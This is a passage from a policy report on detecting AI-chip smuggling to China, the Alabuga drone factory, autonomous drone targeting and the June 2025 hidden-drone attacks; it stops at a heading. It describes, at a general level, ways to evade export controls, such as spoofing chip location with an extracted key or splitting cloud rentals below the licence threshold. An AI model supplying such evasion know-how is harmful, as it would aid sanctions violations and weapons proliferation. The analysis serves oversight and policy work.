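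That doesn't prove all 50,000 went to China. Some could be in storage or in another country, and Epoch's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China. Nuclear inspectors can treat missing material as diversion without showing where it went, but a prosecutor in an export case needs evidence of what happened to the chips.

#### What Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang spent 11 hours answering questions from two House committees on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, as saying that by the end of the day Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. That admission concerned Nvidia chips in general, so it does not establish whether Megaspeed diverted any.

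Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. The hearings did not establish how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considered the most important question of the week. According to the House committees' Republican majority, Huang either did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks the company had made.

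Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. American officials suspect her of spying for China, according to Gioino. Jensen Huang said he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information. The relationship matters for detection because BIS relies on companies like Nvidia to vet their customers and report suspicions.

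#### How long it took

Megaspeed changed ownership in November 2023. The Commerce Department noticed something wrong within about 2 to 14 months of the change, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company 19 months after it. Three years after the change, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List. The company could no longer buy American-made semiconductors, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The department also listed six affiliates, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*.

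McGuire reports that after Nvidia's block, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, which had been one of its main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the export controls did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

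The response took much longer than the detection. At least 22 months passed between the opening of the investigation and the blacklisting, and a buyer can start using a chip soon after it arrives. An early response could still have reduced the number of chips diverted, because they came in many shipments.

The government's reasons for waiting are disputed. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia. It may have held back because a letter could have alerted the suspects while investigators were still gathering evidence. But not warning suppliers also left honest ones free to keep selling, and makes it harder to show that any dishonest ones knew what they were doing.

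### Supermicro: suspects inside the supply chain

In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accused several of the server maker's own employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company, which the indictment calls Company-1. Police arrested one Supermicro executive. Epoch AI thinks that Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies.

Prosecutors say that $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted there.

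Few dates in the case are public:

- **April and May 2025:** the $510 million worth of servers allegedly reaches China.
- **July 2025:** the *Financial Times* reports that smugglers have moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China since April, and mentions Supermicro's products repeatedly. Some of these may be the servers in the indictment.
- **By 29 April 2026:** the indictment is public.

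BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 before the indictment. Epoch AI says the hold came long before the indictment but does not date it, so it is unclear how long the alleged scheme ran before BIS noticed or intervened. The charges became public within a year of the April and May deliveries, and BIS must have known of the problem well before the charges became public.

The case shows a weakness in relying on industry tips. If the allegations are true, the people handling the sales had a reason to stay silent. Company-1's lack of space would have been easier for an outsider to spot, because an inspector visiting its premises could have seen, without tracing the servers to China, that it had bought far more than it could use.

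### How many chips nobody noticed

Epoch AI used indictments and investigative journalism to identify twelve cases of alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that computing power. Without those two cases, the public record would cover only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and eight times Epoch's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch's yearly estimates rise from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

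To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch has to guess how much smuggling was detected:

smuggled total = computing power in known cases × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Suppose, to simplify the calculation, that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. The total would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000.

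| Assumed detection rate | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full calculation from these cases gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. Changing the detection rate alone produces almost all of that range. Epoch's main text gives the detection rate as 10% to 80%, although a note puts the upper end at 60%. The median detection rate is about 25%.

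Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. Epoch based its assumption partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Those discoveries make the total easier to estimate, but they come after the chips have arrived, so the warning time is negative.

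Epoch's second method starts from the sellers in China, where trading the chips is legal and journalists have found dozens of sellers. For 2024, Epoch assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then allowed for buyers who import chips without using a dealer. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's overall estimate combines the two methods, with more weight on the first.

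The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both. Other estimates offer less confirmation than they seem to. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but he built on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch's second method also draws on that estimate.

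#### What outsiders can find in public records

The Washington research group C4ADS searched for diverted chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three pathways:

- **Direct purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and the sellers lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
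- **Shipments through third countries.** Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- **Opaque ownership.** Megaspeed's example is by far the largest. Kondi found a web of beneficial owners who may have ties to China.

The first two pathways add up to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. This is a poor measure of how much smuggling takes these routes, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. The count would miss chips that a smuggler described as ordinary computer parts. Kondi therefore thinks the figures almost certainly understate the problem.

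Public records are still useful for finding suspects. The average diverted shipment was worth about $270,000, so open-source intelligence can detect deals this small if the paperwork lists the contents accurately. It works much less well for large deals with false paperwork, which matter more for coercive power.

### Timing a chip's reply

If a chip could prove its location, BIS would not need to reconstruct its journey from paperwork. One way to do this is to measure how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the server knows which chip is answering. The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

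maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 1 millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometres away, so it is not in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to include southern China. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

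A slow reply is only a lead, since a congested network or an indirect cable route could also cause it. Investigators would have to follow up with a visit or another test.

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal timing with inventory software, other electronic ways of locating a chip, such as GPS, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

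The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than signal timing. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and he warned that signal timing has serious limitations.

One is precision. The trade publication Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not one data centre from its neighbour.

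Another weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then leave a device with the key in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in China. The paper proposes recognising each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. This method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

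The broadest objection to tracking chips is that location matters less than control. *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone. Location data could still have helped investigators in the Megaspeed case work out what had happened to 50,000 chips, though it would have been much less useful for finding out who was using the other 86,000.

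#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location checks on advanced chips. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. They could check locations physically or with software, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains.

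Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. In reply, the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The passage does not ban a company from adding one.

On 30 November 2026, while Congress was still considering the bill, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

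The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, compared with the 20.2 million advanced AI chips of all makes in Epoch's world total. It relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support, so it excludes the older Hopper generation. Hopper chips made up about 83% of the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers moved to China in 2024. The new requirement also won't help much with chips that smugglers already have, since their owners have no reason to install the tool.

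### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country and accessing them over the internet. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so customs has no record of the customer, and a location check would show every chip in its permitted place.

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, and Epoch left them out of its smuggling estimate. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

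*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

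"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centres of that size are too small for BIS to find reliably in satellite images.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS will now see many sales to those countries before the chips leave, which it could not do when Megaspeed was buying.

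#### What a cloud provider can know

The remote-access rule depends on what a company knows about its customers. Under American export law, a company that is aware something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and it cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. A cloud provider knows which account rents its chips, how many the account uses and who pays. It can also ask for company records and look up the directors.

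It is harder to know who ultimately owns the customer. A provider that checked Megaspeed's registration after November 2023 would have found a Singaporean company. To apply the new rule, the provider would have to identify the ultimate parent, which a customer could hide by adding another company in between. The provider also earns money from the customer, which gives it a reason to accept a plausible answer.

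BIS has already made such checks a condition of some sales. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to run rigorous know-your-customer checks and prevent unauthorised remote access. This leaves much of the monitoring to companies in China, where American agents have little power to verify it.

A customer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals among providers. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked, sharing resources and data as one system. If ten unconnected providers each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, the company would have 7,000, but no provider would cross the threshold. BIS might treat the data centres as linked if the customer used them together to train one model, but each provider would see only its own part of the work. Someone would have to compare the providers'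 customer records to notice the pattern.

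## The Alabuga drone factory in Russia

A drone factory needs buildings, workers and a steady supply of parts, so it leaves more physical traces than a rented chip. Europe's largest attack-drone factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres from Ukraine. It makes versions of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia calls its version the Geran-2.

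Outsiders knew of the plan before the plant had delivered any drones, yet the plant went on to produce thousands a month. The Shaheds it made in 2023 flew to fixed coordinates and didn't need AI. The case therefore tests whether monitors can detect the mass production of drones, regardless of whether people or AI choose the targets.

### Intelligence, a leak and job adverts

In November 2022 The Washington Post reported that Russia and Iran had agreed to make the drones at Alabuga. A month later the White House accused Iran of preparing to help Russia produce them, according to Al-Monitor (2023). On 9 June 2023 the White House released a satellite image of the site, taken in April. AP's *U.S. says Iran is helping Russia build an attack drone factory* (2023) reported that American intelligence officials believed the plant could be operational early in 2024.

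That August the Post published documents from someone who worked on the project and opposed the invasion of Ukraine. The documents included factory blueprints, staff records and a plan to deliver 6,000 drones by September 2025. Under the plan, Alabuga would first reassemble drones that arrived from Iran in pieces, then make the bodies itself, and finally build more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help.

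The managers had tried to prevent leaks. A retired officer of Russia's security service ran security, highly skilled staff had their passports taken away, and engineers wrote "boats" for drones and "bumpers" for explosives. But the plan called for about 2,400 workers, 810 on each of three shifts, and one person was enough to expose it.

The plant also had to advertise for workers. Its Telegram channel invited women aged 16 to 22 to start a career at a training centre for drone production. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) cites investigators who found 745 paid placements and reviews for the zone's technical college on 550 Russian YouTube channels. In one promotional video, a student said he checked parts at the world's largest drone factory. Adverts like this reveal what a building is for, which a satellite image rarely can. They are less reliable when the employer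 lies. Recruiters often told foreign applicants they would work in hospitality or "modern manufacturing".

By July 2025 Russia was showing off the factory. In a CNN report carried by RNZ (2025), David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, took this as a sign of growing confidence. A group plotting a coup would have more reason to keep its factory secret than a state that is already at war.

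### What a drone factory looks like from above

The think tank CSIS went back through years of satellite images to date each stage of construction. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026), which uses another spelling of the zone's name, describes these signatures:

| Date | Visible in the images | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Work starts on two large halls | Any factory; the project predates the drone deal |
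| August 2022 | Paving, and lorries delivering equipment | Any factory |
| June–July 2023 | Metal netting over both roofs | Any site that fears drone attacks |
| August–September 2023 | A covered walkway and a complete security wall | Any site with secrets or valuable goods |
| September 2025 | A concrete store covered with earth | Very little except explosives |

The most telling signs appeared late. The netting went up two or three months after Alabuga began supplying the army, and the explosives store appeared two years later. Russia had also taken over halls already under construction, so there was no new land clearing to notice, much as at xAI's converted factory in Memphis. An analyst with only satellite images would have had little reason to pick out these two halls in 2022. Once intelligence and the leak had identified them, the images helped analysts follow their growth.

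The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* reports that the two halls had much less snow on their roofs than the buildings around them in a winter image. That suggests the halls were heated and in use, but a heated furniture workshop would look the same.

By early 2026, CSIS had counted up to 116 buildings in the drone complex and enough finished housing for about 20,000 workers. It cautions that satellite images alone cannot confirm how many drones the plant makes or which models. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) reports that Russia is building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, slightly more than the area of one of the original halls. Satellite images showed the construction but won't show the activity inside.

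### The leaked plan and the real output

Outside experts underestimated the plant even after reading its plans. Albright's institute, which reviewed the leaked documents for the Post, judged in August 2023 that Alabuga was at least a month behind schedule and unlikely to deliver 6,000 drones on time.

The next estimate came from an October 2023 video of wreckage, which showed part of a Geran-2 with the serial number 421. The series had stood at 002 in early July, so *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2023) deduced that Russia had made at least 420 in that time, or about 3.5 a day. It presented this as a minimum because the highest serial number filmed is unlikely to be the highest in existence, and at least one drone had a number from another series.

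*Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) instead estimates production from the Ukrainian air force's launch counts. Russia had launched about 4,000 Shaheds by the end of 2023. About 1,100 of them were launched before Alabuga supplied any, and another 600 came from Iran as kits. That left 2,300 with bodies made at Alabuga between April and December, or 256 a month.

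| Period | Leaked plan, drones a month | Estimate from launches, drones a month |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | 148 | 256 |
| January–August 2024 | 226 | 444 |

By this count, Alabuga had supplied its 6,000 drones by the end of August 2024, a year early. The method assumes that Russia launches everything it makes. A growing stockpile would make the estimate too low, and decoys that observers mistook for Shaheds would make it too high. The method also counts drones only after they have flown, so it is of little use as a warning.

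The figures for 2026 are far higher. Russia launched 6,583 Shahed-type drones in April, including 4,335 strike drones made at Alabuga, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. These 4,335 drones equal 72% of the number in the original contract. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence put production of two newer models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, at about 3,000 a month, according to *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026).

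Ukrainian intelligence also says Russia plans to make 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys this year. At April's rate, the yearly total would be about 52,000 strike drones, so the plan is plausible, although both figures come from Ukraine.

A supplier's records can give much earlier warning than a count of drone launches. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029.

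### Months of warning, and a slower response

The warning time depends on which dates count as detection and readiness, and both are debatable. The table gives the time from both the first press report and the White House disclosure to each of three stages of production.

| Detected in | First deliveries, April 2023 | Regular production, September 2023 | About 400 drones a month, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
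| November 2022 | 5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| June 2023 | −2 months | 3 months | 7 months |

CSIS concluded from the finished wall, the traffic and the crates outside that regular production was under way by September 2023, so that is the best date for the start of mass production. The press report gave the public ten months' warning, while the official disclosure gave only three. Governments may have had longer, since the press report relied on officials who already knew.

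The United States and its allies did not use this time well. In mid-November 2023 they had still not imposed sanctions on the plant's owner, according to Reuters' *Construction progresses at Russian plant for Iranian drones* (2023). That December, 13 months after the press report, the United States and the European Union began to sanction companies and people connected to Alabuga, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*. Sanctions take further time to work.

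The warning had some effects. The leaked documents made it harder for Iran to claim neutrality and gave governments a list of parts to block. Ukraine also knew where to strike. But satellite images from about a week after its first attack, in April 2024, showed progress on the roof repairs, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) thought the rooftop cages might explain why the drones had not hit the main halls directly. An attack a year later left a crater and minimal damage. By May 2026, Ukrainska Pravda had counted only three strikes, two of which failed to reach their targets, and at least 23 air-defence positions around the site.

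None of this stopped the plant from growing. It might have grown faster without sanctions, but output ran well ahead of the plan, so any delay was too small to protect Ukraine. Earlier detection would have helped only if governments had also acted sooner or had stronger measures to use.

### How a drone comes to choose its own target

Before launching a basic Shahed, a crew enters the coordinates of its target. The drone finds its position by satellite navigation, and motion sensors keep it on course if it loses the signal. It has no information about what is at the coordinates, so if the target is a lorry that has since driven away, the drone still hits the place where the lorry was.

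A drone that finds its own targets needs a camera and a computer on board. The computer runs a program, trained on labelled pictures, that marks possible targets in each video frame and scores each one, such as 0.9 for "lorry". Another part of the program picks a target, for example the one with the highest score above 0.8, and steers the drone to keep it in the middle of the picture. The body, engine and explosive can be the same as in a drone without this ability.

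Many drones fall between the two. An operator may choose the lorry on a screen and let the software follow it for the last few hundred metres, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Such a drone already has the hardware to search alone, and a single instruction in its program may determine whether it waits for the operator's choice. A drone may also carry a camera and computer only to navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

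Delivering and installing the computers therefore leaves almost nothing for satellites to detect. If each boxed computer takes up half a litre, enough of them for April's 4,335 strike drones would fill about 2.2 cubic metres, which a single van could carry. Workers could install them in the same halls as before, or in a small workshop far from the factory.

People and documents can reveal more. The papers leaked in 2023 described the engineers' interest in swarm attacks, in which several drones would coordinate a strike by themselves. They were evidence of that ambition but did not establish that the plant had built such a drone.

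### What investigators learn from wreckage

When a drone crashes without burning up, investigators can take it apart, photograph the circuit boards, read the makers' names and part numbers, and compare them with those from earlier wrecks. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, used this method to conclude in the summer of 2023 that Russia had begun making its own version of the Shahed.

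The same work showed that Russia was adding AI hardware to its drones. Ukrainian investigators have reported finding Nvidia Jetson modules in newer Russian attack drones. A Jetson is a computer about the size of a bank card, which Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and factory machines. It is powerful enough to recognise objects in live video.

Finding a Jetson doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, since the computer could equally have handled navigation or followed a target that an operator had picked. To tell these apart, investigators need to recover the software from the memory chips, which may be encrypted or destroyed. Even with the software, they may not know which settings the crew used on that flight.

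The war at least gives investigators many wrecked drones to examine. Albright and colleagues calculated that Ukraine intercepted about 86% of the Shaheds launched between April 2023 and August 2024. If 5% of drones carried a new module and investigators examined 50 intact wrecks chosen at random, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one module. If only 1% carried it, the chance would be 39%.

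But wreckage appears only after the first attack, so it provides no warning of that attack. A government that stored autonomous drones for use against its own people, or a group planning a coup, would leave no wreckage until it struck.

### Controlling parts that anyone can buy

Any Jetson in a Russian drone got there despite Western bans on exporting electronics to Russia. Such parts are harder to control than data-centre chips because they are cheap, small and common in civilian products. The best-documented test of these controls is the Shahed's ordinary electronics.

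An inventory among the leaked papers listed 130 electronic components, of which Russia made only four. Western companies, mostly American, made over 90% of the chips and other electrical parts. The unit that steers the drone contained 21 components from Texas Instruments. None of the items was exclusively military or on the US Commerce Department's list of sensitive technology, but they fell under the near-total ban on electronics exports to Russia.

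The ban initially made these components hard to source, which the documents describe as an immediate problem. But one spreadsheet listed Western parts as available inside Russia and two large American distributors as potential suppliers. The documents do not suggest that any Western manufacturer sold directly to the project. A part could reach Alabuga through several resellers, each placing an order that looked ordinary.

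China then became the main source of help. *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, by the research group Frontelligence, names Chinese suppliers and the Russian customers and intermediaries that served the plant. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that Russia could not keep up its pace of production without Chinese components (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). Governments can thus use trade records to identify whom to sanction, but a ban has little effect when a large manufacturing country does not join it.

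The orders would be hard to detect by their size. If the design still needed 130 components, April's strike drones would have used about 560,000 components in total. That is a lot for one factory but very little for the world's electronics trade, and buyers can spread the orders over many companies. The controls failed to prevent mass production. Judging by launches, monthly output rose by about 73% between 2023 and 2024 and then grew roughly tenfold by April 2026, all while the ban was in force. The controls may have raised costs, and Albright and colleagues listed a shortage of foreign components as one possible reason for a dip in the summer of 2024, along with lower demand and stockpiling.

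### Could inspectors verify a limit on autonomy?

Sceptics of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that nobody could check whether states obey it. A state could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator's approval, then install different software after they leave. Supporters reply that inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence, so a cheating state would have to falsify all of them.

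| Evidence | What inspectors could learn | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Design records | Whether engineers planned and trained the drone to select targets | A state can keep a second set of records, and the real ones contain military secrets |
| Logs of attacks | Whether a person approved each target | The state controls the logs, and the drone may be destroyed before sending its own |
| Inspection of drones | Whether they have a camera, a computer and a radio link | The same parts have permitted uses, and the software can change |
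| Trials on a test range | Whether the drone attacks without approval in the tested conditions | A forbidden mode may stay off until someone enters a code |

Cryptography could make logs harder to falsify without revealing secrets. After each attack, the state would compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole log, and send only this code to an international body. If another state later complained of an illegal attack, the accused state would hand over the log and inspectors would recompute the code, which would differ if even one character of the log had been changed.

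This would prove that nobody had altered the log since the attack, but not that the log was true when it was written. An officer could record an approval for every target without looking at the screen, or leave an attack out. A treaty could treat any attack without a log as a violation, whatever the explanation, as nuclear safeguards do with missing plutonium, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the software had done.

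A limit on hardware would be easier to check. If a treaty banned cameras on long-range attack drones, an inspector could open a drone and look for one. But armies want cameras for navigation and human operators, so they are unlikely to accept such a ban. Many states instead want limits that concern human control, which depends on software and how soldiers use it.

The sceptics are right that none of these methods would reliably expose a secret stock of autonomous drones before its first use. This is a weaker argument against having a treaty at all, because logs and wreckage could still help establish who was responsible afterwards, and the risk of exposure might deter some violations. States have accepted weaker checks before. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors since it took effect in 1975, although the Soviet Union's large secret programme shows the risk of going without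 them.

### The talks in Geneva

For now, inspectors would have no agreed limit to enforce. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026).

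The dispute was mainly about law. Russia argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. Most participating governments thought the laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes a draft from about two in the morning on the final night that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

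The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step after a decade of talks, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in war, but not widely. Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. That could produce a treaty sooner, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

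## Hidden drones: the June 2025 attacks in Russia and Iran

A stock of small drones takes up far less room than the factory at Alabuga. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia and then Israel attacked Iran with drones that their agents had placed inside the target country, and neither Russia nor Iran stopped the attacks. Both were acts of war by states, not attempts to seize power, but they are a test of whether large security services can find a hidden arsenal in their own country.

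### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 small drones took off from lorries near four Russian air bases and attacked bombers parked in the open. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had hidden the drones in ordinary road freight, and the Russian drivers did not know what they were carrying. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A fifth attack failed when the lorry caught fire on the way and its driver died.

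President Volodymyr Zelensky said that evening, in *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), that Ukraine had used 117 drones after more than a year and a half of preparation, and that Russia had lost over forty aircraft. The SBU later put the number destroyed at 41, in *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*.

The figures for the number of drones and the preparation time come only from Ukraine. Outsiders could check the damage, because burnt-out bombers show up in satellite images. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, compares such images with footage of the attack. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives an American assessment, and Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gives one from NATO.

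| Who counted | Destroyed | Destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | 41 |
| NATO official | At least 10–13 | 40 |
| American officials | About 10 | Up to 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14, or 22 with possible cases |

The outside counts of destroyed aircraft are close to one another, but the SBU's is more than three times as high. Janes counted twelve, made up of eleven bombers and a transport plane. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) also gives eleven bombers, based on similar evidence. Estimates of damage vary more, probably because a hole in a wing is harder to see in satellite images than a wreck. DW reported that Russia's defence ministry acknowledged on the day of the attack that several aircraft had caught fire. According to Meduza's *Kyiv's patsies* (2025), however, Moscow has claimed that none were destroyed.

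### What Russia could have noticed

The SBU says it ran the operation through a front company in Chelyabinsk, with premises near an office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Baza, a Telegram channel with ties to the security agencies, reported that the suspected organiser opened a freight business in October 2024 and acquired lorries that December. If Baza is right, official records held traces of the operation for six to eight months before the attack, but those traces looked like those of any new haulage firm.

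Customs officers had a better chance of finding the equipment, because it had to cross the border and some of it was under sanctions. RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's operation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the SBU exploited corruption in Russian customs. Sanctioned electronics may not have stood out anyway, since Russia's own drone factories depended on them.

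The operation came closest to exposure when one driver accidentally uncovered the drones. He rang the organiser, who explained them away, and the driver carried on. Other drivers had noticed smaller oddities. In Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025), the wife of driver Mikhail Ryumin recalled that his employer had paid him for two months to repair an old lorry before its first trip. When it broke down on the road, the employer said he was in China and couldn't help. She also recalled that the travel documents were in order and the job seemed ordinary.

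Russian authorities reacted only after the drones were in the air. Security forces raided a Chelyabinsk warehouse that evening, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian warehouse reportedly storing Ukrainian drones raided by security forces* (2025). The suspected organiser appeared in the interior ministry's wanted database on 5 June, but he had reportedly left for Kazakhstan days before the attack.

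Russia would have needed only a short warning, because police can stop a lorry within hours. Governments, by comparison, took 13 months to impose sanctions over Alabuga. If the driver who saw the drones had rung the police instead of his boss, the police might have had time to stop at least his lorry and alert the air bases.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

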